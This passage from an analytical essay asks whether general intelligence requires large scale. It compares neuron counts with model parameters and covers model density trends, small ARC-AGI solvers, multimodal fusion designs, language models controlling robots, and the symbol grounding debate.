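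The neuron counts that Zhao and colleagues give for the macaque (1.3 billion) and the human (86 billion) are not comparable. The human figure covers the whole brain, but the macaque figure, according to the paper they cite, covers only the neocortex and hippocampus. The neocortex makes up most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is heavily involved in perception, language and planning. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Comparing similar brain regions therefore gives a human-to-macaque ratio of roughly 12 to 1 instead of 66 to 1.

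Humans do not have the most neurons either. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The elephant may need so many there to control its trunk and to communicate by infrasound. Its cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, a third as many.

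Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that intelligence correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex. They had previously proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, which would rank elephants far above humans. The cortex may well be the better measure, but because they revised their rule after seeing the data, it needs a test on other large brains.

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, almost twice the human number. That estimate comes from stereology, in which researchers count cells in small samples of tissue and extrapolate to the whole. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead ground up the entire right half of a minke whale's brain, block by block, into a suspension of cell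 nuclei, then stained and counted the nuclei that belonged to neurons. They estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion from stereology for the same species, and they suspect that the older studies sampled too little tissue. Their earlier work predicts around 3 billion for a pilot whale too. They examined only half of one brain and were defending their own theory, but the method has given consistent results in over 200 species, so humans probably do have the most cortical neurons.

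Even so, the number of cortical neurons doesn't separate general minds from others very cleanly. The review gives three studies of human brains with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion, which is less than the gorilla's count of around 8 billion. Some of that overlap may be measurement error, but if the counts are even roughly right, something besides the number of neurons makes a mind general.

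Small brains can also do more than their size suggests. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, a hundredth of a human's, but its neurons are so densely packed that the region equivalent to the cortex has over a billion of them, close to the number in a macaque's cortex. Ravens have set aside a tool for a task that came hours later, and New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs. Honeybees have only about a million neurons, but in 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues taught them to enter whichever arm of a maze matched the colour at the entrance. The bees then followed the same rule with striped patterns they had never seen, so they had learned something like "choose the same" rather than "choose blue".

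Bees can learn an abstract rule and apply it to new material, so an animal doesn't need billions of neurons to do this. That ability doesn't make bees generally intelligent, however. Comparing species can't tell us how large a general mind has to be, because humans are the only species with such broad abilities, and their language, long childhoods and schools may also contribute to that breadth.

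### Why a parameter is not a neuron

Zhao and colleagues compare neurons in animals with parameters in language models as if they were equivalent. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Nearly all of a model's parameters are these weights, so a parameter is more like a synapse, the connection between two neurons, than like a neuron. Zhao and colleagues say a neuron can have up to 10,000 synapses. Even with 1,000 per neuron, a human brain would have 86 trillion synapses, about 500 times GPT-3's parameter count.

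Comparing the brain's synapses with a language model's weights is unreliable. A synapse's strength changes with recent activity, and it sometimes fails to pass on a signal, so one number describes it badly. On the other hand, a language model uses the same weights for every token it reads, while a brain has to grow a separate synapse wherever it needs a connection. There is no agreed way to convert synapses into weights, so the size of the human brain doesn't imply any particular size for a machine.

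### How fast models are shrinking

Developers can often transfer a large model's abilities to a much smaller one. One technique is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher can provide a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the one that came next. The student can therefore learn that "cat" was almost as likely as "dog" and that "Tuesday" was unlikely. Alternatively, the teacher can write worked solutions to problems for the student to train on.

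Better data and training methods also let small models catch up. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how large a model of that design would have to be to match another model's test scores. They then defined

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{parameters the reference design would need}}{\text{parameters the model actually has}}$$

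A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model four months after that model came out.

This rate overstates how fast methods improve. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model is trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer who trains a small model on 15 trillion gets a higher density from more data, which is another component of scale, without improving the method. The pace also doesn't seem to have held on every test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) quotes a newer doubling time of 3.5 months, which would multiply density by more than a thousand in three years, but its own example is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026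 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, a tenfold gain.

Distillation is not the main cause of the trend. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models, and models pruned by deleting parameters, usually had a lower density than the originals.

Li also tested whether the model size needed for factual knowledge shrinks over time as it does for skill, using 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning. Some require the year an obscure institution opened, and others require a little-known computer scientist's field and one genuine piece of their work. Among 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy for models of the same size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law predicts 1.29. Accuracy did rise reliably with model size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion.

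A model has to store facts such as a university's founding year, because they can't be deduced. Even someone who knows roughly how old universities are needs about 9 bits to record the exact year, and networks store something like 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Reasoning is different because one procedure, such as long multiplication, covers endless cases.

A system that knows a great many facts has to be large unless it can look them up, but human-level general intelligence doesn't require that many facts. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, would take about a trillion parameters, and no person knows nearly that much. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains around a billion bits, which would fit into half a billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. His estimate is crude, but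 even if it is a hundred times too low, the model would be less than a third the size of GPT-3.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

If reasoning requires few parameters, a very small network should be able to reason. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents such a network, the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters. The model has only two layers and compensates by running them repeatedly.

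Jolicoeur-Martineau's model works with the puzzle, its current answer and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each pass, it updates the scratch paper six times and then revises the answer once. Three passes make a round, which is equivalent to a network 42 layers deep, and the model goes through up to 16 rounds. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it starts from. For ARC-AGI, the model trained only on the ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, each in up to 1,000 versions made by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. At test time, it solves all the versions of a puzzle and submits the most common answers.

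These are its scores on the public evaluation puzzles, in per cent, beside those of some large language models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

In "Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks", a two-layer network solved 87.4 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles, but a four-layer version solved only 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted, memorising the few training examples instead of learning the rule. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, in which extra parameters help little without extra data.

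Other people have had similar results. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that reached the same level after an hour and a half of training on one gaming graphics card. CompressARC, which won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, trains on a single puzzle at a time with no outside data at all, and solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, did without a neural network altogether. Their program searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the examples, and scored 13.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. (They did give it hand-written pattern detectors, so some of the intelligence is theirs.)

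### The ARC Prize 2026 entries

The ARC Prize competition limits how much hardware an entry can use. Entries for ARC-AGI-2 run without internet access on four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and have 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The winning team in 2025 scored 24.03 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later four teams passed 85 per cent, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

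Limited hardware can still run a large model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would fill about 350 gigabytes, but the four graphics cards hold only 96 between them. Frieder made it fit by deleting some of its experts, which are blocks of parameters used only for certain tokens, and storing the rest at 3 bits per parameter. Distillation then recovered some of the lost performance. On each puzzle, several copies of the model independently write programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, test them on the examples, and pass them to another copy for revision.

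The same model played the ARC-AGI-3 games on a single larger card and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent on the private leaderboard. ARC Prize (2026) describes the lab's mid-year entry as a small open language model that plays by writing and running code.

The most informative result about size comes from Faisal, who reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is far above the 7.8 per cent that the Tiny Recursive Model scored a year earlier on different puzzles, and it is also above the winning score of 2025. Entries with pretrained models scored far higher.

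### Are the small systems narrow, or is their scale borrowed?

A defender of scale can answer that the systems trained from scratch are narrow and that the broad ones got their abilities from something large.

The Tiny Recursive Model is narrow. It outputs only grids, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle. The design that solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus solved none of the mazes. The model also learns a separate code for each ARC puzzle, so it can't attempt a new one until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. At most, its results show that the reasoning in these puzzles takes very few parameters. That is still evidence against the view that reasoning appears only in huge models.

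The second half is correct for Frieder's entry, which started from a model that a well-funded company had pretrained. Many other small language models also depend on larger ones, because their developers train them on text that larger models generated. If large models have to come first, scale may be necessary in practice.

General intelligence would not need great size in principle, even if developers had to train a large model first to produce a small one. If a developer distils a general model of a trillion parameters into one with 10 billion and the small model is still general, then a general system can have 10 billion parameters.

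Nobody has yet shown conclusively that a small system can be general. Compressed models lose obscure facts first, as expected from Li's results, and it is unclear how much else they lose. Nobody has trained a broad system from scratch at the size of the 76-million-parameter ARC entry. The smallest size for a general system is unknown, but the evidence from fact storage and ARC-AGI suggests that it is well below that of today's leading models.

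### Learning from less

Scale includes training data as well as size, and the gap between people and machines is much wider in data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. Children also learn from what they see and touch, but children born blind still learn to talk from a similar number of words.

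A bigger network would not close this gap. If we put 130 million tokens into DeepMind's scaling formula and make the network infinitely large, the predicted loss is about 3.9, with either the original constants or the corrected ones. That loss is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, compared with seven for Chinchilla. This calculation applies the formula to far less data than DeepMind tested, and it ignores the benefit of reading the same text several times. Still, it suggests that the number of synapses in children's brains doesn't fully explain how they learn from so little data, and that they must also learn in a better way or start with more built in.

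In Musser's article, Joscha Bach complains that current models have to train on the internet. He also says that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better than a person, despite having read far less. Such a system may be possible, but none exists yet, and as a definition of general intelligence this is too strict because it excludes every human being.

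The usual answer to Bach is that a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, and on this view pretraining corresponds to evolution rather than to childhood. It would then be fair to compare what a person learns in a lifetime with what a model learns after training. Models do much better on this comparison. Frieder's system had never seen the ARC-AGI-3 games it played and did not adjust its parameters to them. It tried a few actions at a time and recorded which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Its score of 75.56 per cent implies fairly efficient learning, because the score depends on using few actions.

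However, evolution can't have done the same job as pretraining, because the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't specify the strengths of 86 trillion synapses. It can specify how to build a brain, what the brain should attend to and how its synapses should change with experience. Evolution also didn't prepare anyone for algebra or chess, which are far too recent. It mostly passed on a very good way of learning, which AI developers would have to match with better methods rather than more text.

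This partly supports Bach. Evolution took a very long time to find its method of learning, but the instructions for it fit into less than a gigabyte, so a similar method for machines, once found, might also be short. However, the brain that grows from those instructions has tens of trillions of synapses, so humans are no evidence that a general system can be small, though they are good evidence that it can get by on little reading.

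## How models combine text, images, sound and action

Zhao and colleagues hold that a general system must be able to learn from any modality. In practice, engineers have mostly achieved this by converting pictures, recordings and even the movements of a robot arm into tokens, as they do with text, because language models already process long sequences of tokens.

### From a photograph to 196 tokens

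Take a colour photograph that is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. In the method that Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published in 2020 as the Vision Transformer, a program cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Fourteen patches fit along each side, which makes 14 × 14 = 196. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network turns patch i, written as xᵢ, into a token:

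$$z_i = E\,x_i + p_i$$

E is a table of numbers learned in training, and pᵢ is a list of numbers that marks where the patch was in the picture. The result, zᵢ, is a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length as the vectors the model uses for words.

From then on, the network can process image patches and words in the same way. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance scores the network computes. If the user asks what colour the dog's collar is, the vector for "collar" can take in information from the patches around the dog's neck.

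Images with more detail take more computation to process. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many tokens and, because attention compares tokens in pairs, sixteen times as many comparisons.

### Three ways to connect pictures with words

Cutting up a picture doesn't tell a network what the picture shows. One way to teach it is contrastive training, which OpenAI used in 2021 for a model called CLIP. Alec Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained two networks side by side. One turns an image into a single vector, and the other does the same for a caption. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is

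$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where uᵢ is the vector for image i and vᵢ the vector for its caption, both scaled to length 1. Their product u·v is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The learned number τ controls how strongly small differences count. The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for an image, and the second is the probability of the right image for a caption. This is the same kind of score as pretraining loss, except that the model chooses among captions or images instead of tokens. Batches had 32,768 pairs, so random guessing would give a loss of about 10.4.

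CLIP's training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others. CLIP can then recognise categories it wasn't trained to recognise. A user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption closer to the image. Zhao and colleagues point out that some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, much as a neuron in one patient's brain did for the actress Halle Berry. Written words can therefore mislead CLIP. When OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP also can't answer a question in words, because it can only score how well images and text match.

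To build a model that answers questions about images, developers can attach an image network like CLIP's, called a vision encoder, to a language model that has already been trained. DeepMind did this in 2022 with Flamingo, which kept the parameters of the language model Chinchilla unchanged and added new layers between the existing ones to bring in information from the image. A gate on each new layer started at zero, so Flamingo behaved exactly like Chinchilla at the start of training, and the gates opened only as far as the images helped. LLaVA, released by Haotian Liu and colleagues in 2023, is simpler. It uses a single learned table of numbers to convert the output of CLIP's encoder into vectors that an open language model can process as if they were words. Liu and colleagues first trained only this table, then the table and the language model together. Researchers call both designs late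 fusion, because each modality goes through its own network before the results are combined.

In early fusion, one network learns from text and images together from the start, and it receives image patches with almost no processing. A model that learns all its modalities from scratch is also called natively multimodal.

Another option uses fewer resources and involves no fusion. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls it delegated perception: a language model uses a separate program to describe the picture and then works from the description, so it loses anything the description omits.

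### Which design scales better

Late fusion was long the default, but nobody knew whether it was better or merely convenient. To test this, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters. The usual training mixture was 45 per cent captioned images, 45 per cent documents combining text and pictures, and 10 per cent plain text. They split images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels became 256 tokens.

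DeepMind's formula for Chinchilla also fitted these models, with similar exponents. Ten times the compute cut early fusion's average loss by about 11 per cent, and late fusion improved at almost the same rate. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes. It also needed fewer parameters for the same result, trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about images, models with 1.5 billion parameters scored nearly the same with either method, averaging 47.6 per cent with early fusion and 46.8 with late fusion.

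These late-fusion models lacked the design's main practical advantage, which is that a developer can start with an existing language model. Shukor and colleagues tested that separately, using a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. A model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents. Starting with a trained language model therefore gives a long head start with language and a short one with images, which is a good reason for a small laboratory to attach an encoder to one.

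Mokaria and colleagues see a different trade-off in their survey, with early fusion giving stronger perception and reasoning, and late fusion being lighter and quicker to run. But they compared finished systems, including large commercial early-fusion models whose makers have published little about the design. Shukor and colleagues varied the design while holding compute fixed, so their result is better evidence about fusion itself. Their result is less certain for leading models, which are far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model whose loss their formula predicted well. High-resolution images also remain awkward for early fusion because they produce so many tokens.

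### Sound, video and robot commands

Sound needs an extra step, in which a program measures how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment. This turns the recording into a kind of picture with time along one side. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, turns a 30-second clip into 1,500 vectors. A system that works on the sound itself can also use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

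Video is a series of pictures, and representing them all can take too many tokens. At one frame per second and 196 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes about 700,000 tokens. Developers therefore skip frames or use fewer tokens for each one.

Models can output movement in the same way. RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind, represents each step of a robot arm's movement with eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one for whether to stop. The researchers divided each continuous range into 256 levels and gave each level its own token. The model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and predicts the next eight tokens as it would predict words. Such models, called vision-language-action models, learn mainly from demonstrations. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test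 for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the test's designer explains that a person remotely operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers train the model on the recordings.

General-purpose language models usually control robots by another route. They look at camera images and write short programs that move the robot.

### Does a second modality improve the first?

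Adding images lets a model do new things. Zhao and colleagues' claim that it also makes the model better with text rests on their weak comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the source they cite, contains a better one, because it gives exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. These are some of them:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4, no vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
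| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 298 | 298 | 213 |
| SAT Math (of 800) | 700 | 690 | 590 |
| GRE Quantitative (of 170) | 163 | 157 | 147 |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round (of 60) | 36 | 38 | 24 |
| AMC 10 mathematics (of 150) | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| AMC 12 mathematics (of 150) | 60 | 48 | 30 |

Adding vision raised GPT-4's score on 7 of the 34 results in the full table, lowered it on 2 and left 25 unchanged. Without vision, GPT-4 still beat GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 results and tied on the other 10, so it kept nearly all of its improvement over the older model.

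The exams relevant to Zhao and colleagues' claim are the eight whose multiple-choice questions had no pictures, such as SAT reading and the sommelier tests. GPT-4 got the same score on each of them with and without vision, which doesn't support the claim. OpenAI doesn't state whether the no-vision scores come from the same network with the images withheld or from a version that never trained on images. If it was the same network, the scores had to match, so they aren't evidence about the effect of training on images. If it was a different version, training on images made no measurable difference to performance on text.

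Some experiments show that modalities can interfere with each other. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) lists several ways this happens: a model may rely on its dominant modality and ignore the rest, learn misleading patterns from one modality that hurt its performance on another, or overfit one modality while it is still learning the next.

Training a language model on other modalities can weaken its language skills, and small models suffer most. In 2023 Danny Driess and colleagues at Google trained PaLM-E by connecting vision encoders and robot data to language models that were already trained. The version with 12 billion parameters lost 87 per cent of its performance on tests of language generation, while the version with 562 billion lost 4 per cent. The same year, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta studied pairs of modalities in more than 250 training runs. In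 their formula, a pair gains a fixed benefit from sharing a network, offset by penalties that shrink as the network and its data grow. The formula implied that speech and text would start to help each other at around 30 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a model of that size on both, and it outperformed models trained on either alone.

That is the best evidence that a second modality can improve the first, though speech may be unusually helpful because it carries the same language as text. Images help a text model less. Liang distinguishes between information that two modalities share, information that only one has, and information that appears only when they are combined, such as sarcasm in a cheerful sentence spoken in a flat voice. A photograph of a dog mostly adds information that text alone doesn't carry, which is very useful for answering questions about that dog but helps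 little with unrelated subjects such as contract law.

Shukor and colleagues trained models with eight experts and let each model learn which expert should process each token. Experts in the early and final layers specialised in either images or text, while those in the middle layers were less specialised. This fits Zhao and colleagues' idea that a dog is one concept however it is represented. Forcing a strict separation between image and text experts gave worse results. The models with experts also outperformed ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. The advantage was larger for small models, as one would expect if the modalities were competing for capacity.

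Training on text clearly helps models with images. Flamingo and LLaVA depend on it, since most of their knowledge of the world comes from the language models they are built on. Liang also reports that models trained only on text have some visual knowledge. So far, language has mostly helped the other modalities rather than the reverse, which suggests that multimodality adds new abilities to a model more than it improves existing ones.

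### How well models see

A high score on an exam with pictures doesn't prove that a model used them. In 2024 Lin Chen and colleagues gave models the questions from popular image tests without the images. Google's Gemini Pro still answered 42.9 per cent correctly on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with diagrams, charts and photographs. Some questions could be answered from general knowledge, and others had probably leaked into the training data.

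Running an exam several ways is therefore useful. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) did this with GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. Without the images, the model did well in every subject except mathematics, where 43 per cent of questions require them. On the 2023 mathematics paper it scored 54.55 per cent without images, 65.91 with them, and 75.00 when written captions replaced them. The percentages fit a paper of 44 questions, so captions produced only four more correct answers than images. Still, the model could evidently solve some problems whose images it couldn't see properly. Mokaria and colleagues' view that systems which fuse modalities generally do better than those that convert images and sound into text first therefore holds only if the vision is good enough.

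Models have less room to guess answers from knowledge when a test covers elementary visual skills. BLINK, a 2024 test by Xingyu Fu and colleagues, includes questions such as which of two marked points is nearer to the camera. People scored 95.7 per cent and GPT-4 with vision scored 51.3, while random guessing would score about 38. BabyVision, published in January 2026, consists of tasks that young children can do, such as finding a matching shape or following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent, while the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7, below six-year-olds. The same model could answer science questions that most adults can't, so its weakness was in visual perception.

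Models have improved a great deal since then, at least in spatial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with demonstrations of 3D models it had built of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. The fifth attempt was surprisingly good. Within weeks, several organisations had measured the same skill more rigorously than a single painting could.

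### How well they act

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Before each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

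Failure rates varied widely between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry in the washing machine. A person doing these chores by hand would rarely fail, but a fairer human baseline would be someone steering the same robot remotely, which Artificial Analysis does not give.

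Results on real robots have improved as quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 valid attempts.

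Language models that control robots lag further behind in speed and cost than in ability. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that evaluates robot models, ranks two language models above every system built specifically for robots. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best model finishes about one in ten, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Each attempt costs about $12, so most of the $115 goes to failed attempts. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems where safety matters.

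How a model controls the robot also affects its score. In tests before these autumn results, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They did much better when they supervised a separate network already trained to move the body.

Playground's data also offer evidence on whether skill with robots follows from general ability. Among 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating a rival were about nine times what its coding scores predicted, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly on its predecessor at coding but only modestly at robotics. Playground believes that some companies now train their models specifically for robots. If so, transfer from text and images explains less of Astra's results than it appears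 to, though the same model also writes code and proves theorems.

Specialised models do better on the tasks they were trained for. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's "most capable vision-language-action model". *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 at taking a mug off its hook and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

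Google DeepMind also tried the model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its slot, while a second model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed. That success rate is impressive for a robot handling loose parts, but a factory would still need someone standing by to deal with the one attempt in 25 that fails.

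Nearly all of these systems rely on cameras. Liang calls touch critical to how people handle objects, and considers smell and taste understudied in AI. Yet robots have managed more without touch than specialists expected. The test designer Scientific American interviewed had assumed that a robot would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, by training them on more demonstrations.

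## Whether a system could be general on text alone

Today's leading models can take in pictures and sound, as well as control robots, but they do much of their best work, including mathematics, in text. The question of whether a system could be general on text alone has two parts. One is whether AGI has to handle several modalities because human tasks involve them. The other is whether a system that has never perceived the world can understand anything it reads.

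### Tasks that need more than text

The first question depends on how "general" is defined, which no experiment can settle. Hendrycks and colleagues require vision and hearing, while the lowest of Google DeepMind's levels does not.

An adult born blind would lose the 10 points for visual processing and so fall short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, yet nobody thinks of blind lawyers and mathematicians as narrow intelligences. The test describes what a typical educated adult can do, which is a reasonable target for engineers, but a mind can lack some of those abilities and still be general in the ordinary sense.

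This makes the second question more important. A text-only system that understood what it read would resemble a person with a severe sensory disability. If it understood nothing, we should expect its apparent generality to fail on some tasks.

### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it is about. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how a machine's symbols could have this connection. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in other Chinese words, so that looking up one unfamiliar word only leads to more. Harnad thinks someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know the world the writing is about. Someone with no first language and no experience of the world never could. He argues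 that a program that only manipulates symbols according to their shape is in that second position, and that its symbols have meaning only to us.

His solution has three steps. The senses first produce an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on them, which is enough to tell one horse from another. The mind then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and the name "horse" attaches to those features. Finally, grounded names can combine into descriptions, so a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a definition, without having seen one.

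In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1 per cent of the words were enough to define all the others. Even on Harnad's view, then, a system could learn nearly all of its vocabulary from text once it had learned a small part through the senses.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes grounding among the constraints on any general intelligence. On this view, a system whose internal states are linked to one another only by statistical association does not represent meanings, even if its answers look sensible.

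Harnad's argument is weaker against language models than it first appears. He aimed it at programs that follow explicit rules, and he expected neural networks to help connect symbols to the world, though he meant networks connected to senses. A dictionary is also a poor comparison for training data. Besides definitions, language models are also trained on recipes, accident reports and arguments about who was standing where, which contain a great deal of information about how things behave.

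### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one castaway. It does well at small talk, but when the other castaway asks about building a coconut catapult, or how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no basis for an answer because it has never encountered coconuts, bears or sticks.

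Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on the form of language will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, so they also hold that the system's messages have no meaning.

The prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas language models are trained on the writing of millions, including instructions for building catapults.

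*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a formal result by William Merrill and colleagues on what a learner can extract from assertions alone. If each expression in a language always has the same value, the learner can emulate meaning. If the value changes with context, as it does for "here" or "she", emulation can be impossible for any program. The result concerns perfect emulation, so it doesn't predict how often a real model will make mistakes.

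The claim about meaning could be true even if the octopus never made a mistake. But it would then be irrelevant to most researchers' definitions of AGI, which are based on what a system can do.

### Thinking without senses

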